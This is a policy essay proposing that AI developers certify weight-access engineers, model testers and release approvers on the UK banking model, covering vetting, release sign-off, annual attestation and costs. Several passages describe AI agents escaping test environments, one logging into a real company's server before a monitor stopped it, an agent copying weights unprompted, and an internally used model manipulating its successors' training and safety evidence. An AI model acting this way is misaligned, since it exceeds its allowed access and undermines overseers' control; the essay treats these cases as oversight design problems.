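A security clearance would give an AI developer evidence it can't collect itself, because government investigators can consult intelligence files, examine foreign contacts and interview neighbours. But an American company can't request a clearance just because it has valuable files. The engineer must normally need classified information for government work, and an investigation can take months. Clearance officials also know little about how the engineer treats the company's own rules. A manager can see when an engineer shares passwords or keeps asking for unnecessary access, and a certificate would oblige the manager to take that into account.

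Technical limits work even on people whom vetting has missed. The simplest is two-person approval, which requires a second engineer to agree before anyone can copy or change the weights. If one engineer in 1,000 were a threat, independently of the others, both engineers in a random pair would be threats about once in a million. The real protection is weaker, because an honest but busy second engineer may approve a request without checking it carefully.

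Suppose an engineer with access to model weights refuses nine out of ten improper requests. A thief who can try only once has a 10% chance of success, but if nobody investigates and he can make ten independent attempts, his chance rises to about 65%. The company therefore needs to investigate the requests she refuses.

A cap on how fast data can leave the network gives the security team time to notice someone copying the weights, because the files are large. At 10 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte model would take more than 18 days to copy out. The cap would have done little against Ding, whose documents were small. It also fails if an engineer can carry a disk out of the building, so the company has to control physical access too.

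Another advantage of technical limits over certificates is that they still apply when an outsider steals an honest engineer's password or an AI agent tries to copy weights without being told to. A background check on the engineer would not help in either case.

The engineers who run these controls maintain the approval software, hold the encryption keys and can usually override the system in an emergency, because an outage at night may leave no time to find a second approver. Certification adds the most for these engineers because they can switch off the controls that apply to everyone else. Like the Department of Energy, a developer should first remove access that people don't need and then restrict what those who keep it can do alone. It might then certify a few dozen people thoroughly instead of hundreds as a formality.

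### Foreign nationals

A nuclear-style scheme would exclude many of the people who build frontier models. The Q clearance is generally open only to US citizens, so a developer that copied the requirement would have to deny permanent residents and visa holders access to the weights. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become citizens, and not all need access to weights, but a citizenship rule could still exclude many of them.

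The Ding case is an obvious argument for such a rule. He came to the United States from China in 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before the uploads began. A rule limiting access to citizens would have stopped him, but not one that exempted permanent residents.

Nationality, however, is a poor screening test even on assumptions that favour it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 engineers are foreign nationals and the one threat is certain to be among them. Excluding all 400 would remove the threat and 399 innocent people, so only 0.25% of those excluded would be dangerous, compared with about 1% of those the weak check above flagged. In reality, citizens steal secrets too, and a foreign government that knew about the rule would try to recruit citizens.

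Developers may not be free to require citizenship. American law generally forbids employers to turn away many permanent residents and refugees because they aren't citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. It also forbids discrimination by national origin, with narrow exceptions for national security. A company that adopted a citizenship rule on its own could lose in court, though Congress or the Pentagon could impose one. Britain's standard security check doesn't always require citizenship and depends more on how long someone has lived in the country, normally five years.

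Bank-style certification would be fairer because each person is assessed individually and answers the same questions. An engineer with parents in an authoritarian country may be easier to threaten, but that is a reason to give him somewhere safe to report a threat and to make sure he can't copy the weights alone. If he could, others would have more reason to threaten his parents.

Being refused a certificate would still hurt foreign staff more. An engineer on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing his job to find another sponsor, change his immigration status or leave the country. He might put up with a careless assessment, or not report an approach from a stranger, rather than risk his family having to leave. A developer could reduce that pressure by promising to keep him in a job without access to the weights until any appeal is over.

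## Release approvers

Trading firms already certify people whose work resembles a release approver's. The firms' algorithms place orders without a human choosing each one, so a fault can cost millions before anyone reacts. In the EU, drug manufacturers go further, because they can't sell a batch until a qualified person has personally certified it. AI developers have written their own release procedures, which generally leave the final decision to top executives.

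### Approving a trading algorithm

The FCA's rule SYSC 27.8.23R covers people who approve a trading algorithm, people who decide whether it complies with the firm's obligations, and people with significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of that compliance. Approving an amendment also requires a certificate, and the rule has no exception for small amendments.

A small software change can cause large losses. When Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new code on its eight servers in late July 2012, a technician missed one of them. On 1 August that server sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. An approver who had read only the new code might have found nothing wrong with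 it.

For the FCA, deployment also includes moving an existing algorithm to a trading venue where the firm hasn't traded before. AI developers could adopt a similar rule. A model that has been answering questions in a chat window poses a different risk once customers can let it send emails and run programs, so that step deserves its own approval. The FCA also treats an algorithm as deployed once it can generate orders, even if it hasn't yet done so. By the same standard, a model would count as deployed inside a company as soon as staff could use it.

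When several people have to sign, the FCA treats them all as approvers if each signs for a different aspect of the decision, such as security or legal compliance. If people at different levels sign for the same aspect, only the most senior counts, unless the firm's procedures let that person sign without reviewing the junior's decision in detail, in which case both count. The chief executive of an AI developer will rarely reread the test logs before signing, so under this approach the head of testing who signed first would also need a certificate.

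Trading firms also need an approver under a separate law. Article 5(2) of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which the UK kept after Brexit, requires a person designated by senior management to authorise the deployment or substantial update of an algorithm. Abolishing the certification tier wouldn't by itself remove this requirement.

The Regulation also limits the damage a bad approval can do. Before deployment, the firm must set limits, including caps on the number and value of the algorithm's orders and the number of venues that receive them. It must test in an environment separate from live trading. An outside supplier may provide that environment, but the firm remains fully responsible for the testing. Under a similar rule, the AI developers whose models escaped from Irregular's tests would themselves have been responsible for the open connection.

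Under the PRA's *Testing and deployment* expectations, a competent team that didn't develop the code should test it and note any material differences between the test environment and the live one. If the team finds defects, the firm may need to ban or restrict the algorithm, and it should keep an auditable record of unresolved problems. The PRA also expects firms to treat any variation of an algorithm, such as a regional version, as a new algorithm that needs its own testing and approval. An AI developer may adjust a model's instructions or filters several times a week, so it would find this hard to follow literally and would have to define which changes are serious enough for a full review.

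The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money applied the 2017 Regulation. Most had documented procedures that made clear who was accountable for deployment, and most defined a material change consistently. They introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Some required a senior manager to approve all changes, even minor ones. Some also checked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. An AI developer that constantly updates its models would need to do the same.

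Other firms had unclear procedures, or had never written down what counted as a material change. Some boards received no information about deployments. The FCA found that compliance staff who lacked technical knowledge could do little to challenge how the algorithms traded. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA used attestations, which are formal assurances firms give the regulator, to make sure that two of the ten firms made the necessary improvements.

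The certification rules had applied to firms of this kind since December 2019, yet in 2025 some still hadn't made clear who owned key steps in deployment. Evidently a firm can certify individuals without settling who is responsible for what. The review didn't measure whether certified approvers make better decisions.

### The Qualified Person in medicine

The EU's Directive 2001/83/EC requires every authorised manufacturer of medicines to have at least one Qualified Person at its disposal. This person must normally have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a closely related subject. They also need practical experience, usually two years, of analysing and checking medicines at an authorised manufacturer.

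She is personally responsible for making sure each batch complies with the law and with the product's marketing authorisation, the official permission to sell it. She certifies each batch in a register, which must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. If she neglects her duties, the authorities can take action against her, and a member state may suspend her as soon as proceedings begin.

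When a Qualified Person refuses to certify a batch, the company can't sell it. The Directive gives the chief executive no power to overrule her. The company can investigate the fault and come back with new evidence, or destroy the batch. It could also ask a second Qualified Person, who would take on the same personal duty and might wonder why the first refused. The Directive doesn't protect her from dismissal. As a further safeguard, France requires a company's responsible pharmacist to inform the national medicines agency when the pharmacist and management disagree about applying public health rules.

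The Qualified Person who certifies batches of medicine in the EU doesn't have to repeat every test herself. The EU's manufacturing guidelines let her rely on the company's quality system and delegate many of the checks, as long as she keeps confirming that this reliance is justified. An AI release approver would have to work in much the same way, since no one person could rerun all the tests in the time available.

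The comparison with a pharmacist fails because AI has no approved specification for a safe model. A batch of tablets has a specification that states how much of the active ingredient each tablet should contain, and a laboratory can measure it. An AI release approver would have to make a judgement that a competent colleague might disagree with, which weakens the case for giving her an absolute veto. Outsiders could also infer less about her decisions from her qualifications alone than they can about a pharmacist's.

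### Who decides at three developers

AI developers' release procedures come largely from safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the main evidence is a Risk Report. The report covers what the company's models can do, how they could cause harm and what safeguards are in place, and explains why the company thinks the benefits of training or deploying them justify the risks. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. Under the 2025 version, this officer and the chief executive together made the final decision about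 whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but describes its current governance commitments as similar to the old ones.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has a supervisory role. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it can approve the company's choice of reviewers. The changes Anthropic announced that month also entitled the Trust to regular briefings, but did not give it the power to block a release.

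Anthropic suggests in its policy that a developer might write one risk analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. This would save a lot of work, but someone would have to decide whether each new model belongs in the category, and that person would effectively be a release approver. A mistake could allow a dangerous model to be released without its own review.

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff prepare reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. Delaware's attorney general said in October 2025 that the committee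 could halt a release even if the model met the company's thresholds.

At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, the company may make the model generally available only after an appropriate governance body has found the safety case adequate. The company named several internal councils that review such matters but did not name an individual who signs the approval.

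Under the banking model, chief executives, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the most senior council members would belong to the senior tier. The certification tier would cover the staff below them whose sign-off is required, such as the heads of testing, safeguards and security. At OpenAI, a rule that covered only people who "approve" a release might miss the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. The second part of the trading rule, which covers deciding whether an algorithm complies, would fit the group better because its members judge whether the safeguards meet the company's own standard. An AI rule would need to cover both approving releases and judging compliance.

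Certification would also have to cover people who approve models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic warns in its policy that an AI system used widely inside a developer could manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers a review before internal deployment. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, argues that the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its policy has no binding provisions on internal use. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could skip the internal review without breaking that framework.

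The same August report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of one of the report's risk assessments. Such a review may well find errors that people miss, but an approver should know which parts of her evidence an AI model wrote or checked, and whether that model is the one whose release she is considering.

### One release from start to finish

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model. The approver leads a small review team and holds a certificate for release decisions. Ten working days before the launch, she receives the testers' results, a report on the safeguards, a statement from the security team and a list of known defects. The company's release software blocks publication unless she signs or the chief executive overrides her in writing.

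She first checks whether the evidence is about the right model. The test report identifies the model by a code calculated from its weights, and the code doesn't match the version the company intends to release. Engineers had trained the model for three more weeks after the tests to make it better at following instructions. They considered this a minor change.

The release approver asks the testers to repeat the most important tests. On one hacking task, the earlier version had succeeded in 3 of 50 runs, or 6%. The new version succeeds in 14 of 50, or 28%. If the extra training had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards above a 20% success rate. The true rate could still be slightly below 20%, but she has no good reason to assume so.

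She then considers whether the safeguards are strong enough. The safeguards team tested them thoroughly in the chat window. But the company also plans to sell access to programmers, whose software could send the model thousands of requests an hour without anyone reading the answers. Nobody has tested the safeguards under those conditions.

She offers to approve a smaller release rather than reject the original outright. The company could give the model to 200 customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, with no access for outside software. Her approval would expire after 30 days unless the missing tests had produced good results. These conditions, like a trading firm's caps and pilot trades, would let the company learn something before it took a larger risk.

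The head of sales insists on a full release, so the approver refuses. In her refusal, she specifies the exact version of the model, which evidence is missing, and what would change her mind. The last part matters to the company because a refusal that no result could reverse would be hard to tell from stubbornness.

The chief executive can still override the release approver, and he may have a good reason. For example, if a rival already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a delay would do little to protect the public. But he has to write down his reasons and sign the release himself, so the approver never has to sign off on a decision she opposed. The company sends his reasons and the signed release to the board's safety committee before the launch.

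The company then completes the record. Article 5(7) of the 2017 Regulation would be a poor template. It requires trading firms to record when they made a material change, what it was, who made it and who approved it. If one approver refuses and her boss approves, the firm can comply by recording only the boss. If the firm abandons the change, it doesn't have to record anything. An AI developer should also record the refusal, the conditions she offered, the chief executive's reasons, and how long she had to read the evidence.

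In this example, a certificate would make the most difference at the first step. Before certifying her, the company could have given her an old release file with the wrong version code and seen whether she noticed. The certificate would matter less for the conditions, because software can enforce the customer limit regardless of who approved it. It would make no difference to the override, because the chief executive doesn't have to follow her opinion even if she is certified as fit to give it.

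The certificate would stop the head of sales from asking an uncertified friend in his own department to approve a release. But if the company had 15 certified approvers, he could still look for the most lenient one. To prevent that, the company should assign approvers by rota and attach any refusal to the file, so that the next person to open it reads the objections first.

### When a refusal counts

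Certification has some value even if the approver can be penalized for refusing a release or the company doesn't record her refusal. A competent person with no power can still catch mistakes that nobody wants to make. The approver in the example found that the tests covered the wrong version, which almost any chief executive would want to know. Her power to refuse becomes important when the company would rather not hear what she has found.

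The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's management reversed it. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice president signed it instead. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

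McDonald knew his job and was willing to say no. But the presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final decision hadn't known about the engineers' continued opposition. A recorded refusal must therefore also reach the final decision-maker before the decision is made, and it should go there directly rather than through a manager who wants to launch.

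Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified about the events of that night, then reversed the demotion under pressure from Congress. Few approvers can count on such intervention. Whistleblower protection covers some cases, and since early 2026 Anthropic has given staff more ways to report breaches of its safety policy. A less visible penalty, such as giving an approver's next three releases to someone else, is harder to prevent. Assigning releases by rota would make it easier to spot.

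A company can also go ahead without asking its approvers. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed it. The New York Times reported this in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after an initial denial. The board's members couldn't refuse a test that nobody had brought to them, however well qualified they were. Certification helps in such a case only if the release system blocks any model that lacks a certified person's signature or a recorded override.

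An approver with too much protection might refuse too often. If people blame her for every dangerous release but never for a needless delay, she risks nothing by refusing, while patients or researchers may go without a useful tool. A medicines manufacturer can point to the specification when its Qualified Person refuses unreasonably. An AI developer has no comparable specification, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

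For these reasons, a refusal that halts the release until a named executive overrides it in writing seems better suited to AI than an absolute veto. A mistaken refusal does little harm, since the executive can explain why it is wrong and proceed. If the refusal is justified, an executive who overrides it has to accept responsibility knowing the approver's objections. This won't stop a reckless chief executive who is willing to sign the override. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, developers should restrict even the chief executive's ability to get around the rules on internal use. A similar limit on releases would have to come from the board or from outside the company.

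An inspector could use the records to see whether approvers have any real influence. If a developer made 60 releases in a year and its approvers refused none, they may be signing whatever they receive, or their questions may have led the teams to fix the problems first. The inspector should therefore count the files approvers sent back and the conditions they imposed, as well as outright refusals. She should also read some of the overridden refusals in full and check what happened after those releases.

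Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he proposes letting regulators block commercial releases as well as internal training and deployment if they find the risk unacceptable. A regulator with that power couldn't examine every update to every model. If developers had to tell it before launch whenever they overrode a release approver's refusal, it would know which releases to examine first.

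## What an annual attestation would require

A banker's certificate expires after a year at most, so the bank has to reassess her fitness even if nobody has complained. An AI developer could use the same cycle for testers, release approvers and engineers with access to model weights. It would need to change some of the banking procedure, especially who makes the assessment and what happens between renewals.

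### From issue to expiry

Section 63F of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires a firm to be satisfied that a person is fit and proper before certifying her, so a firm that is undecided can't issue a certificate. The certificate also has to describe her work, but the FCA Handbook lets a firm do so in broad terms and cover several functions in one certificate, as long as it has assessed her for all of them. An AI developer would do better with narrow wording, because software can turn "cyber tests of unreleased models" into a list of permissions but can't do the same with "research".

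The 12 months begin on the day of issue, so a certificate issued on 1 March 2026 expires at the end of 28 February 2027, and a firm that renews two weeks early loses those two weeks. The FCA reads the Act as allowing shorter certificates, and argues that making a firm keep a certificate in force for longer than it thinks best would undermine the purpose of the regime. An AI law should state this option explicitly, because an employee who receives a three-month certificate may well dispute it.

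Section 63F allows no grace period. If an employee's certificate expires on Friday and the assessor is on holiday, she should do no certified work on Monday, although she keeps her job and can do other work. An AI developer could revoke her access automatically when the certificate expires. But a backlog of renewals might then leave nobody on call to fix a storage failure, so the company should start each renewal about six weeks early and spread renewals over the year. The hypothetical developer with 165 people to certify would renew about 14 certificates a month.

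The firm's duty to give written notice of a refusal is already a weak safeguard, and it applies only when the firm has considered someone's fitness and decided not to issue a certificate. According to FCA guidance, a firm may withdraw a certificate during the year, for example after a significant change of job, but section 63F doesn't mention withdrawal. Read literally, the section gives employees no right to a notice if the firm withdraws their certificate or lets it expire. An AI law should require written reasons in all these cases. Otherwise, an employer could avoid giving reasons by letting the certificate expire.

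Many certified staff appear in a public directory as well as in their firm's own record. In April 2026 the FCA extended the deadline for most directory updates from seven working days to 20, but kept the shorter limit for staff who leave. An AI developer shouldn't publish such a directory, because a list of the engineers who can read model weights would help spies choose targets. It could show the list to an inspector instead. It should also close a former engineer's access much sooner than seven days after they leave.

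The same reforms made renewal simpler. The FCA now says that a firm can send certificates by email, and that it can make certification part of its yearly staff appraisal and include the certificate in the written appraisal. It expects a renewal to be less detailed than a first assessment because the firm should already have dealt with any major change when it happened. A renewal doesn't always need a new criminal records check, but firms may choose to run one where needed, especially if the last was some time ago, according to Mondaq's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reforms*.

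Combining renewal with the appraisal saves time, but it would suit AI developers badly because appraisals usually affect pay. A tester has good reason not to admit a mistake in the conversation that decides her bonus. The company could hold the two in different months and still let the assessor read the appraisal.

The senior manager responsible for certification at a bank doesn't have to sign every certificate, but she has to make sure the firm has a proper process for issuing them. An AI developer would need to give an executive the same responsibility, preferably someone who doesn't run research or sales, since those departments would lose staff or launches if the firm refused a certificate.

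### Three statements in one form

"Attestation" can mean the employee's declaration about herself, the assessor's judgement on the evidence, or the company's signed decision to certify her. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, so each needs its own signature.

The employee is accountable for her declaration. If a banker hides a paid consultancy, the lie itself can breach the Conduct Rules and counts against her fitness. An AI developer would have to write an equivalent rule into its employment contracts. It should also ask precise questions. "Has anyone other than the company paid you since your last renewal?" is harder to misunderstand than "Do you have any conflicts of interest?"

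The assessor is responsible for examining the evidence and reporting it honestly. If he writes that he compared two test reports with the logs but never opened the logs, his statement is false even if the tester's work was perfect. He has done nothing wrong if he worked carefully and a skilled liar still fooled him. The form should therefore ask him to list what he examined and what he found, because a ticked box marked "competent" would look the same in both cases.

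The firm certifies only that it is satisfied that the engineer is fit and proper. The certificate is false if nobody was really satisfied, for instance because a manager issued 40 certificates in one afternoon with nothing in the files, but it doesn't become false if the engineer steals a model six months later. In banking, the firm is responsible for a false certificate, and the regulators can also penalise the senior manager in charge of the process if she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

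No regulator has that power over an AI executive. But California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. If a company's framework promised yearly certification and the company claimed to have done it based on those empty files, the state could seek a penalty from the company.

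### A form for the three AI roles

The table sets out a possible form. It is an illustration, and no developer is known to use it.

| Who | The employee declares | The assessor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Shares, outside work, other payments and job offers from rivals | Last year's declaration and the company's share records |
| Everyone | Incidents she was involved in and rules she broke | The incident log and disciplinary records |
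| Everyone | Access she no longer needs | Access logs for unexplained use, and permissions the company can remove |
| Everyone | Training since the last renewal | Whether it covered the tools she now uses |
| Testers | Runs she left out of a report, and why | Two reports against the raw logs, and her isolation checks before ten runs |
| Engineers with weight access | Approaches from strangers, threats, and any copies outside approved storage | Copies and downloads against approved requests, and every emergency override |
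| Release approvers | Pressure to sign, and decisions in which she had a personal interest | Three past decisions, including a disputed one, and how long she had to read each file |

Asking engineers which access they don't need is the easiest way to reduce risk, because the company can revoke that access the same day. Revoking it makes the company safer regardless of the engineer's character.

An honest employee may forget an incident from ten months ago, and the assessor shouldn't treat the omission as a lie. The company could show the employee its incident log before she signs and ask her to correct or add to it. This would help forgetful employees, but it would also show dishonest ones what the company doesn't know. For engineers with access to model weights, the assessor could therefore withhold the detailed access logs until after the declaration.

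### A renewal during an investigation

In a hypothetical case, a tester's certificate expires on 30 November. On 3 November she set up a hacking exercise, and an agent in it got out of the test environment and logged into a real company's server. A monitor stopped it after 40 minutes. The developer immediately barred her from starting test runs, kept her on full pay, and began an investigation that it expects to finish in mid-January.

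She reports the incident in her declaration. She writes that she tested the environment's isolation at 4 p.m. and started the run at 9 p.m., although the company requires a test within an hour of the start. She also writes that she never received the alert that the monitor should have sent to her phone at 9.20.

The assessor leads a different testing team. Her own manager gives evidence but doesn't decide, because he set the deadline she was working to. The logged times match her account. The logs also show that a network engineer opened an outside connection at 6 p.m. without telling the testers. The assessor reviews ten earlier runs and finds two more in which she checked too early, both in weeks when her manager had brought a deadline forward. Nobody can yet say whether the alert reached her, because the phone company hasn't supplied its records.

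If the company renewed the certificate for the full term, it would be declaring itself satisfied while still waiting for an answer that bears on the employee's honesty. It could withdraw the certificate later, but someone would have to start that process, perhaps against the wishes of a manager who needs her. A short certificate avoids this problem because it expires unless someone renews it.

Refusing to certify her would be unfair on the evidence so far. She broke a rule about timing, and a colleague's unannounced change caused the rest of the problem. Under banking-style references, the company would also pass the finding on to other employers, despite having made it before knowing what happened.

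The assessor recommends a certificate that lasts until 28 February, about six weeks after the investigation should end. It lets her design tests and read transcripts, but she can't start a run unless a colleague has checked the connection within the previous hour. The release software enforces this. The executive responsible for certification agrees and signs. Section 63F contains nothing about such conditions, though a bank could partly achieve the same effect by leaving a task out of the certificate's description of the job.

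Short certificates can also become a punishment. If a company renewed a staff member's certificate for three months at a time over two years, she would never be more than three months from losing her work, yet she would have no refusal to appeal. She should have the right to appeal a second short certificate in a row.

She might also resign in December. When the FCA proposed its guidance on references for people who leave during an investigation, some respondents raised concerns about fairness and unproven allegations. The developer could limit its reference to what it had established, that she checked the connection too early three times, and add that one question remained open.

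The phone records arrive in January. If they show that the alert went to a number she gave up last year, the company can restore the full certificate and correct its contact list. It should also raise the moved deadlines when her manager's certificate comes up for renewal. If the records show that she read the alert and dismissed it, she lied in her declaration. That would justify a refusal even though the original mistake was small.

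### Every year or whenever something changes

With annual renewal, a problem that is equally likely to begin on any day will have lasted six months on average by the next renewal. Quarterly renewal would reduce that to about six weeks, but the developer would have to carry out 660 assessments a year instead of 165.

The alternative is to reassess people when an event prompts it. One respondent asked the PRA for assessments based around "trigger points". The PRA replied in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) that section 63F currently requires yearly assessments and that the regulator would consider more fundamental changes in the next phase of reform. The proposals of October 2026 would end the yearly cycle. According to the National Law Review, the remaining FCA rules would require firms to check honesty and competence on appointment and whenever there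 is reason to do so.

That leaves the firm to decide what counts as a reason. An inspector can easily count overdue renewals when every certificate is dated. Without dates, she would first have to show that the firm knew something that should have prompted a check. The FCA is asking which features of the tier it should keep if certification survives, though Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) considers its survival unlikely. An AI scheme would have good reason to keep a fixed renewal date.

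Triggers also miss slow changes, such as an engineer collecting a few more permissions each month or an approver reading a little less of each file. And if incidents trigger reassessment, people have a reason not to report them. The company could make people less afraid to report by reassessing everyone who worked on the run, so that the review doesn't look like an accusation against the person who spoke up.

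The case for triggers is strongest when a change makes someone's skills out of date. For example, a certificate issued in January would not have prompted a tester at the UK's AI Security Institute to reconsider in June whether agents should have open internet access.

It would be better to base the trigger for a new skills check on what the model can do than on "a new model generation", because the developer chooses the version numbers and could call a large advance a minor update. A tester could need a new check when a model does substantially better than its predecessor on a dangerous task, when it can work unsupervised for much longer, or when the testing software changes. She would repeat only the relevant exercises and justify again any risky settings she had carried over. These changes would not require a new check of her finances.

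The events that should trigger a new check differ by role. A new storage system matters more to an engineer who moves weights than a new model does. An approver needs a new check when the company starts a new kind of release, such as publishing weights for the first time. After an absence of six months or more, anyone in these roles should show that they know the current procedures before regaining access.

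A change of role is already a trigger in banking, but the firm may not need to issue a new certificate if it decides that no reassessment is needed and the existing certificate is broad enough to cover the new role. Broad wording therefore makes it easier for a manager to move someone without anyone asking whether she is ready, which is another reason for an AI developer to write narrow certificates.

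Combining yearly renewals with reassessments triggered by events need not be much work. Suppose the hypothetical developer has two major advances a year that affect all 40 testers, 25 changes of role, ten people involved in incidents and eight long absences. That makes 123 short reassessments on top of the 165 renewals. The US Department of Energy does something similar with its nuclear workers, recertifying them yearly and removing them immediately when a concern arises.

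### What it would cost

The FCA estimates that ending certification would save firms £133 million a year, according to Katten. That is roughly £957 for each of the approximately 139,000 certified people. At the same rate, certifying 165 people would cost an AI developer about £158,000 a year.

Dividing by the 261,000 functions instead gives about £510 per function, or £89,000 for the developer's 175 certified roles. The lower figure is probably less reliable, because much of the work concerns the person, not the function. TheCityUK's *Our response to the HM Treasury, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential* (2025), a submission from an industry body, supports this. It says that removing duplicate certifications wouldn't cut the total cost of certification by the 15% that the FCA estimates it would cut the number of roles.

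Even £957 is likely to understate the cost of checking someone properly, because it covers only what firms would save, and they would still have to assess their staff under other rules. Katten expects supervisors to keep asking firms to show how they do so.

Certification would also cost an AI developer more per person than it costs a bank. A bank can learn much about a mortgage adviser's competence from her exam result, but there is no such exam for testers, so someone senior has to read their work. A security analyst has to review the access logs. Banks can buy standard certification forms and training, while the first few AI developers would have to design their own. A large bank can also spread the fixed costs over thousands of people.

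The following estimate uses invented figures. It assumes that staff time costs £150 an hour and that each renewal takes two hours of the employee's time, eight of the assessor's, three of a security analyst's and one of the signing executive's.

| Work in one year | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 165 renewals at 14 hours | 2,310 | £346,500 |
| Second competence review for 10 people with two roles, at 8 hours | 80 | £12,000 |
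| 123 short reassessments at 3 hours | 369 | £55,350 |
| Outside review of 20 files at 10 hours | 200 | £30,000 |
| Total | 2,959 | £443,850 |

That is about £2,690 a person, nearly three times the banking figure. It excludes the software that links certificates to access, any appeals, and the managers whom a bank would also certify. A company that trains frontier models could afford several times that amount.

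The assessors' time would be harder to find than the money. Eight hours for each of 40 testers comes to 320 hours, or more than eight weeks of one senior tester's work, and the company would probably rather have her testing models. If it gives her no time for assessments, she will do them late at night and badly.

A developer that starts before any law exists might also have to rebuild its system later. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that some banks warned regulators against costly changes that a second round of reform might soon undo, and that the FCA expects the transition to the latest package to cost firms a one-off £61.7 million. It is safest to start with records the developer needs anyway, such as an accurate list of who can read the weights and an incident log that staff trust enough to use.

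### How renewal becomes a formality

A yearly check that almost everyone passes soon becomes a form that people sign without reading. Assessors learn that nobody refuses to certify staff, and that a refusal would mean a difficult meeting, a vacancy and perhaps an appeal, so they copy the previous year's text.

An annual attestation is less reliable when the assessor depends on the person he is assessing. A manager may have one engineer who understands the storage system and no idea how to replace him. Two senior approvers may assess each other every year. The company should take assessors from other teams and bar anyone from assessing a person who assessed them in the past two years. If no other team understands the work, the company could bring in someone from an outside evaluator.

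The refusal rate shows little by itself. Suppose 1% of people in certified roles are unfit and the process catches every one of them. A developer with 165 people in those roles would still have about a 19% chance of having no unfit staff in a given year, and so refusing nobody. Some people will also resign when they see a refusal coming. The company should therefore also count shortened certificates, conditions, permissions removed at renewal, and departures in the two months before a certificate was due to expire.

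If all those numbers are close to zero for several years, an outside reviewer should read the files to find out why. She should choose them herself, at random, because the company would be tempted to show her its best work. If one file in ten contained no real evidence, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one such file.

She should look for wording copied from the previous year and for certificates signed minutes apart. The company's systems can usually show whether the assessor opened the logs he claims to have read. She could also redo two or three assessments from the original evidence without seeing his conclusions.

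The company could also test its assessors. Before the renewals begin, the security team could prepare a file for an invented employee whose declaration contradicts the incident log, and put it among the real ones. If an assessor certifies the invented employee, the company should check the other certificates he has issued before considering whether he needs more training.

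## What ten years of certification in banking showed

UK banks came under the certification rules in March 2016, and people still disagree about whether the rules work. Most of the published evidence is opinion from the firms that have to comply. Those firms mostly praised certification in 2020, but most of those that replied to a 2025 government proposal to take it out of the law supported the change.

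### What firms told the PRA in 2020

Early in 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 of the banks and insurers it supervises, and 120 replied. The *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (PRA, 2020) reports that 86% of firms considered certification mostly or always effective at improving behaviour below senior managers. Most firms (89%) thought it covered the right people, while 10% thought it covered too many. Insurers were less enthusiastic, but they had been certifying staff for little more than a year. The PRA concluded that the evidence gave no reason for major changes.

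Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates. This is a minor problem, because the margin of error on the 86% would be only about six percentage points in a random sample of 120 firms. Even if all 20 firms that didn't reply thought certification useless, nearly three-quarters of the 140 would still have approved of it.

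It matters more that the people who answered the question ran the regime in their firms. They were assessing their own work and reporting the result to their supervisor, and the PRA itself advised caution for that reason. It also left out firms that only the FCA supervises, such as asset managers and financial advisers.

The PRA cited one outside survey, in which the Banking Standards Board asked bank staff whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees had less reason than compliance departments to please the regulator. But the group surveyed grew over those years, and the question was about leaders, who mostly sit above the certification tier.

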